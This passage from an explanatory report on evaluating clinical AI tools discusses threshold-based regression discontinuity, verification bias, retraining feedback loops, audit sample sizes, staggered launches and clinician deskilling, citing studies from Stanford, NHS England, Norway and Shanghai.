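Hospitals can also measure how much the tool's flags affect doctors' decisions without knowing the correct diagnoses. With a threshold of 0.50, a classifier flags an X-ray that scores 0.51 but not one that scores 0.49, although the two patients are about equally likely to be ill. If doctors order CT scans for 30% of patients just above the threshold and 12% of those just below it, the flag probably explains most of the difference. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

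One example involves a blood test without AI. The University of Michigan's records mark a prostate-specific antigen (PSA) result as abnormal above a limit that depends on age, such as 3.5 for men in their fifties. Lewicki, Jiang and colleagues (2025) analysed 38,042 results in *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests*. Crossing the limit multiplied the odds of referral to a urologist by about 10, and the odds of an MRI scan or biopsy by about 14. If doctors referred 5% of men just below the limit, a tenfold rise in the odds would mean referring about 34% of men just above it. The doctors could already see the number, so the mark gave them almost no new information about a man's risk. They still used some discretion, as they referred only about half of the men with a marked result to a urologist within six months.

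A similar jump in CT orders would be harder to interpret if doctors see an AI's flag but not its score. They can't tell when a patient has barely crossed the threshold for a flag, so they reasonably treat her like the average flagged patient. The jump would then reflect the missing score as well as any excessive trust in the AI.

The same method can measure effects on patients. At Stanford Hospital, an alert went to a patient's nurse and doctor when the Epic Deterioration Index, a score for the risk of sudden decline, reached 65. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of 65. At the threshold, the alert lowered the combined risk of an emergency team call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points,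 with a plausible range from 0.8 to 20.1. Among patients whose scores the staff never saw, there was no significant jump at 65, so coincidence is a less likely explanation. But emergency calls and transfers are themselves decisions by staff, and deaths did not clearly change. The alert also prompted a structured meeting between nurse and doctor, so the effect can't be attributed to the score alone.

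A hospital that wants to make this comparison must store the scores below the threshold and keep the threshold fixed while it collects data. But Ramsay and colleagues expect English hospitals to adjust theirs during early use to control demand for further scans. The result also applies only to patients with scores near the threshold, so it can't show whether doctors have stopped looking at X-rays with very low scores, such as 0.05.

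### How missed cases make a label look right

Verification bias can make a low-urgency label look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 of 2,000 patients have a blood clot in the lungs and a scan always finds it.

1. The software gives 1,000 patients a low-urgency level, and 20 of them have a clot. The other 80 clots are among the 1,000 patients with higher levels.
2. Doctors scan half of the higher-urgency patients and find 40 clots. They scan one in ten of the low-urgency patients and find two.
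3. The other 18 low-urgency patients with a clot go home with a different diagnosis, and the record counts them as free of clots.
4. The hospital compares the levels with the record. Of 42 known clots, 40 were in the higher-urgency group, so the software's sensitivity appears to be 95%. It is really 80%.
5. Doctors learn that low-urgency patients almost never have a clot, so they scan only one in 20. They now find one clot in that group, and the apparent sensitivity rises to 98%.

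A triage tool's measured accuracy can improve while care gets worse. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) used simulations to investigate the related danger that too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated.

Following every patient for 30 days weakens the loop. If two thirds of the missed clots are found in that time, the measured sensitivity falls from 95% to 83%, close to the true value. Ly and colleagues used 30-day follow-up for this purpose in the heart failure study. The hospital has to link its records to those of other hospitals and to death registers, or it will lose track of patients who went elsewhere or died at home. Some missed disease is never found, such as a small collapsed lung that heals without treatment, and some of the disease that follow-up finds began after the visit.

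A random audit breaks the loop more directly because the label has no influence on which patients get a further check.

### Retraining on the tool's own effects

If the developer retrains the model on the uncorrected records, the 18 missed patients will be labelled healthy. Patients like them will appear in the training data to have a 0.2% risk of a clot when the true figure is 2%, and the new model may give similar patients even lower scores in future.

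Good care can also distort the data used to retrain the model. Suppose 30 of 100 similar patients would need intensive care, but the software gives them all level 2 and early treatment spares 15 of the 30. The recorded risk is then 15%. If the hospital requires a risk of at least 20% for level 2, a model retrained on that record will move the next 100 such patients down to level 3, and they may miss the early treatment that lowered the risk. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss the remedy of withholding the score for some patients and retraining on them alone. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) points out that leaving treated patients out of the training data is not enough, because the untreated patients are mostly those the model had already rated as low risk.

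Clinicians' habits can also affect a model's scores by changing its inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an intensive care model that relied partly on how recently staff had ordered blood tests, as a sign that they were worried. If a low score reassures staff and they order fewer tests, that could lower the next score. The data do not establish that this happened. The developers' earlier tests on stored records had suggested that the model depended only slightly on test timing.

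A hospital that monitors only a model's accuracy can miss harm the model causes, even with complete records of outcomes. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* for a simplified case in which either everyone or no one received a treatment before the model was introduced. In their example, a hospital starts to reserve radiotherapy for the cancer patients predicted to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who no longer receive it die sooner than they would have, while the model's predictions appear as accurate as before.

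Emergency triage usually directs extra care to high-risk patients, which reverses the pattern. If the extra care works, their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, and the area under the curve falls. It also falls if low-risk patients lose care they needed. Because the same decline can mean that the tool is helping or harming patients, a hospital has to check what happened to each group before it withdraws or retrains the tool.

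### How many normal labels to audit

In an audit of normal labels, an expert rereads a random sample of the X-rays without knowing how the software labelled them. The rule of thumb for silent trials, 3 in *n*, applies here too. It gives the upper 95% limit, the miss rate at which an audit of *n* labels would have only a 5% chance of finding no misses. An audit of 3,000 labels with no misses therefore puts the limit near 0.1%, and one of 6,000 puts it near 0.05%. Each miss that the expert finds raises the limit:

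| Serious misses found | Upper limit, 3,000 labels | Upper limit, 6,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.13% |

Good software will often fail such an audit. If the true rate is 0.05%, an audit of 3,000 labels will find an average of 1.5 misses, and will find none only 22% of the time. A hospital trying to show that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would therefore usually fail, even though the true rate is half that. With 12,000 labels, it would succeed about 60% of the time. At five minutes per X-ray, 3,000 labels take an expert 250 hours and 12,000 take 1,000 hours.

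In the year-long British trial, about one normal label in 400 was a clinically significant miss. At that rate, an audit of 3,000 normal labels would find seven or eight misses, so it can easily detect software that performs no better. Strictly, the count restarts whenever the manufacturer changes the software, and portable X-rays need a separate count.

### Measuring influence while the tool is running

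An audit shows how often the software's labels are wrong, but not what clinicians would have done without them. Four methods can help with that, and each has its own costs:

| Method | What it can show | Cost to patients | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the result for a random sample | How the result changes decisions and outcomes | Some lose a correct warning | Ethical approval and changes to the software |
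| Staggered launch | The effect of the tool and its new procedures together | Some departments wait months for any benefit | A slow launch that it can't repeat |
| Inserted test cases | Whether clinicians catch known errors | Staff spend time on patients who don't exist | Preparing realistic cases and keeping them out of real records |
| Periodic reading without AI | Whether unaided skill is declining | Almost none, if the images are old ones | Paid reading time |

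Hiding the tool's result from clinicians is the clearest way to check their judgement, but it also raises the hardest ethical question. Chislett and colleagues accept that it may be defensible, even without consent, for a Scottish score that family doctors use to predict emergency admissions over the coming year. They reject it for a hospital sepsis alert, which is much closer to triage software, because a missed warning could quickly be fatal and patients are too ill to consent freely.

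The objection to hiding results at random assumes that the alert helps. Those who raise it accept that doctors can be uncertain about a new tool until someone has established its effect. Nobody has done this for most emergency triage tools. The best time to hide results at random is therefore at launch, with a rule for stopping early if one group does clearly worse. Later, a hospital could briefly delay the recommendation for a random 5% of patients until the nurse has entered a triage level. This would record the nurse's unaided judgement without depriving any patient of the warning, but it would not show how the tool affects patients' outcomes.

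Retraining the model requires hiding its result for a larger group of patients. In a department with 50,000 visits a year, hiding the result for 5% of them gives 2,500 patients. If 2% of those need critical care, the model has only 50 critical care cases to learn from. Using only volunteers would avoid hiding the result for patients who hadn't agreed to it, but Chislett and colleagues expect volunteers to differ from other patients, which would make the retrained model less accurate for everyone else.

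In a staggered launch, departments get the tool one after another, preferably in random order, and those still waiting serve as a comparison. Stanford introduced its alert this way, in one ward in January 2021, another in May and two more in October. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a staggered launch across six hospital units, mentions that doctors spend most of the day moving between many units. They could carry habits learned from the tool into units that don't have it yet, which would make its effect look smaller. Other changes can also affect the results. Ramsay and colleagues found that some English hospitals had cut their backlogs through reorganisation and new IT before they switched on the AI.

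Inserted cases are stored X-rays on which the AI is known to be wrong, placed among current patients' X-rays under invented names. Staff should know that the hospital does this, though not which cases are tests. A wrong label must never go on a real patient's X-ray. Each doctor sees too few test cases to be graded individually. If a doctor follows the AI's error on 6 of 20 test cases, the true rate could be from 12% to 54%. A fixed set of cases can show whether a department's habits are changing, but the hospital also needs to check recent patients, because the kinds of cases it sees may have changed. There is no equivalent test for triage nurses, who assess the person in front of them.

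### Looking for lost skill

Clinicians who get used to a tool may become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a Polish study of examinations done without AI, before and after clinics introduced the software. Doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

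Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of such software. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
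| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group had a statistically significant change in skill. This is somewhat reassuring, but the plausible range for the experienced doctors extends down to about 23%, which would be a fall nearly as large as the one in Poland. Most of the doctors had used the AI for only about 100 examinations, far fewer than in years of routine use. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

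An emergency department could test for the same problem by having its doctors read a set of old X-rays without AI, once before the tool is introduced and every few months afterwards. Without the first test, the department could not tell whether a doctor who scored poorly had lost skill or never had it. Doctors may concentrate harder in a test than on a night shift, so steady scores would not rule out that they had become less careful at work.

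### What hospitals and nurses report

NHS England put £21 million into chest imaging AI for 66 hospital trusts in 2023 and expected the tools to be in use by that December. Ramsay and colleagues found that the first trusts began in April 2024 and that 24 of the 66 had started by November. They carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and other sessions, and read 166 documents, but the delays prevented them from studying how staff used the tools in practice. Their evaluation is therefore poor evidence of what happens to clinicians' judgement, though it is good evidence of how long installation takes.

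Hospitals trained staff to read the AI's report only after making their own assessment. A hospital could check whether staff do this by recording when each person opens the image and the AI's result. Some staff still lacked confidence after training and wanted practice on real cases. The trusts had to report figures from before the launch and from 3, 6 and 12 months after it, but the measures that Ramsay and colleagues describe mostly concern speed and cancer detection. Two of the ten networks of trusts in the evaluation specifically included emergency patients, and three more accepted X-rays from any source. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, the plan for the next phase, covers the use of the tools and the experience of staff and patients.

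In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine pilot emergency departments in Shanghai. All had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. Nurses liked the system more if it suited their work, if they understood the reasons for its output, and if they felt able to question or override it without being blamed. Those who liked it more were more willing to keep using it.

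These answers all come from a questionnaire that did not record how often nurses overrode the system or whether they were right to, so a strong intention to use it could reflect sound judgement or a habit of clicking "accept". The nurses' answers did not differ significantly with their years of experience, but in most of the experiments on wrong AI results, experience clearly affected what clinicians did.

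*Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* helps to explain such attitudes through interviews with 18 nurses, 10 of whom had used AI triage. Nurses valued the quick suggestions and thought the software reduced differences caused by fatigue and inexperience, but they worried about its accuracy in complex cases. One said nurses were willing to trust it but did not know how it reached its decisions.

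Clinicians may rely on AI more or less than their stated trust in it suggests. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists gave low ratings to advice they were told came from AI, but relied on it more than those ratings suggested. Radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues mostly considered their AI accurate but underused it.

A hospital could compare what nurses say with what they do by linking each nurse's survey answers to her overrides. The Shanghai survey was anonymous, which encourages honest answers but makes this link impossible. Nurses who know that managers are counting their mistaken overrides may also stop overriding the tool altogether, even when patients need them to. Reporting the figures only for whole departments would reduce that risk, but managers would not know which nurses need help.
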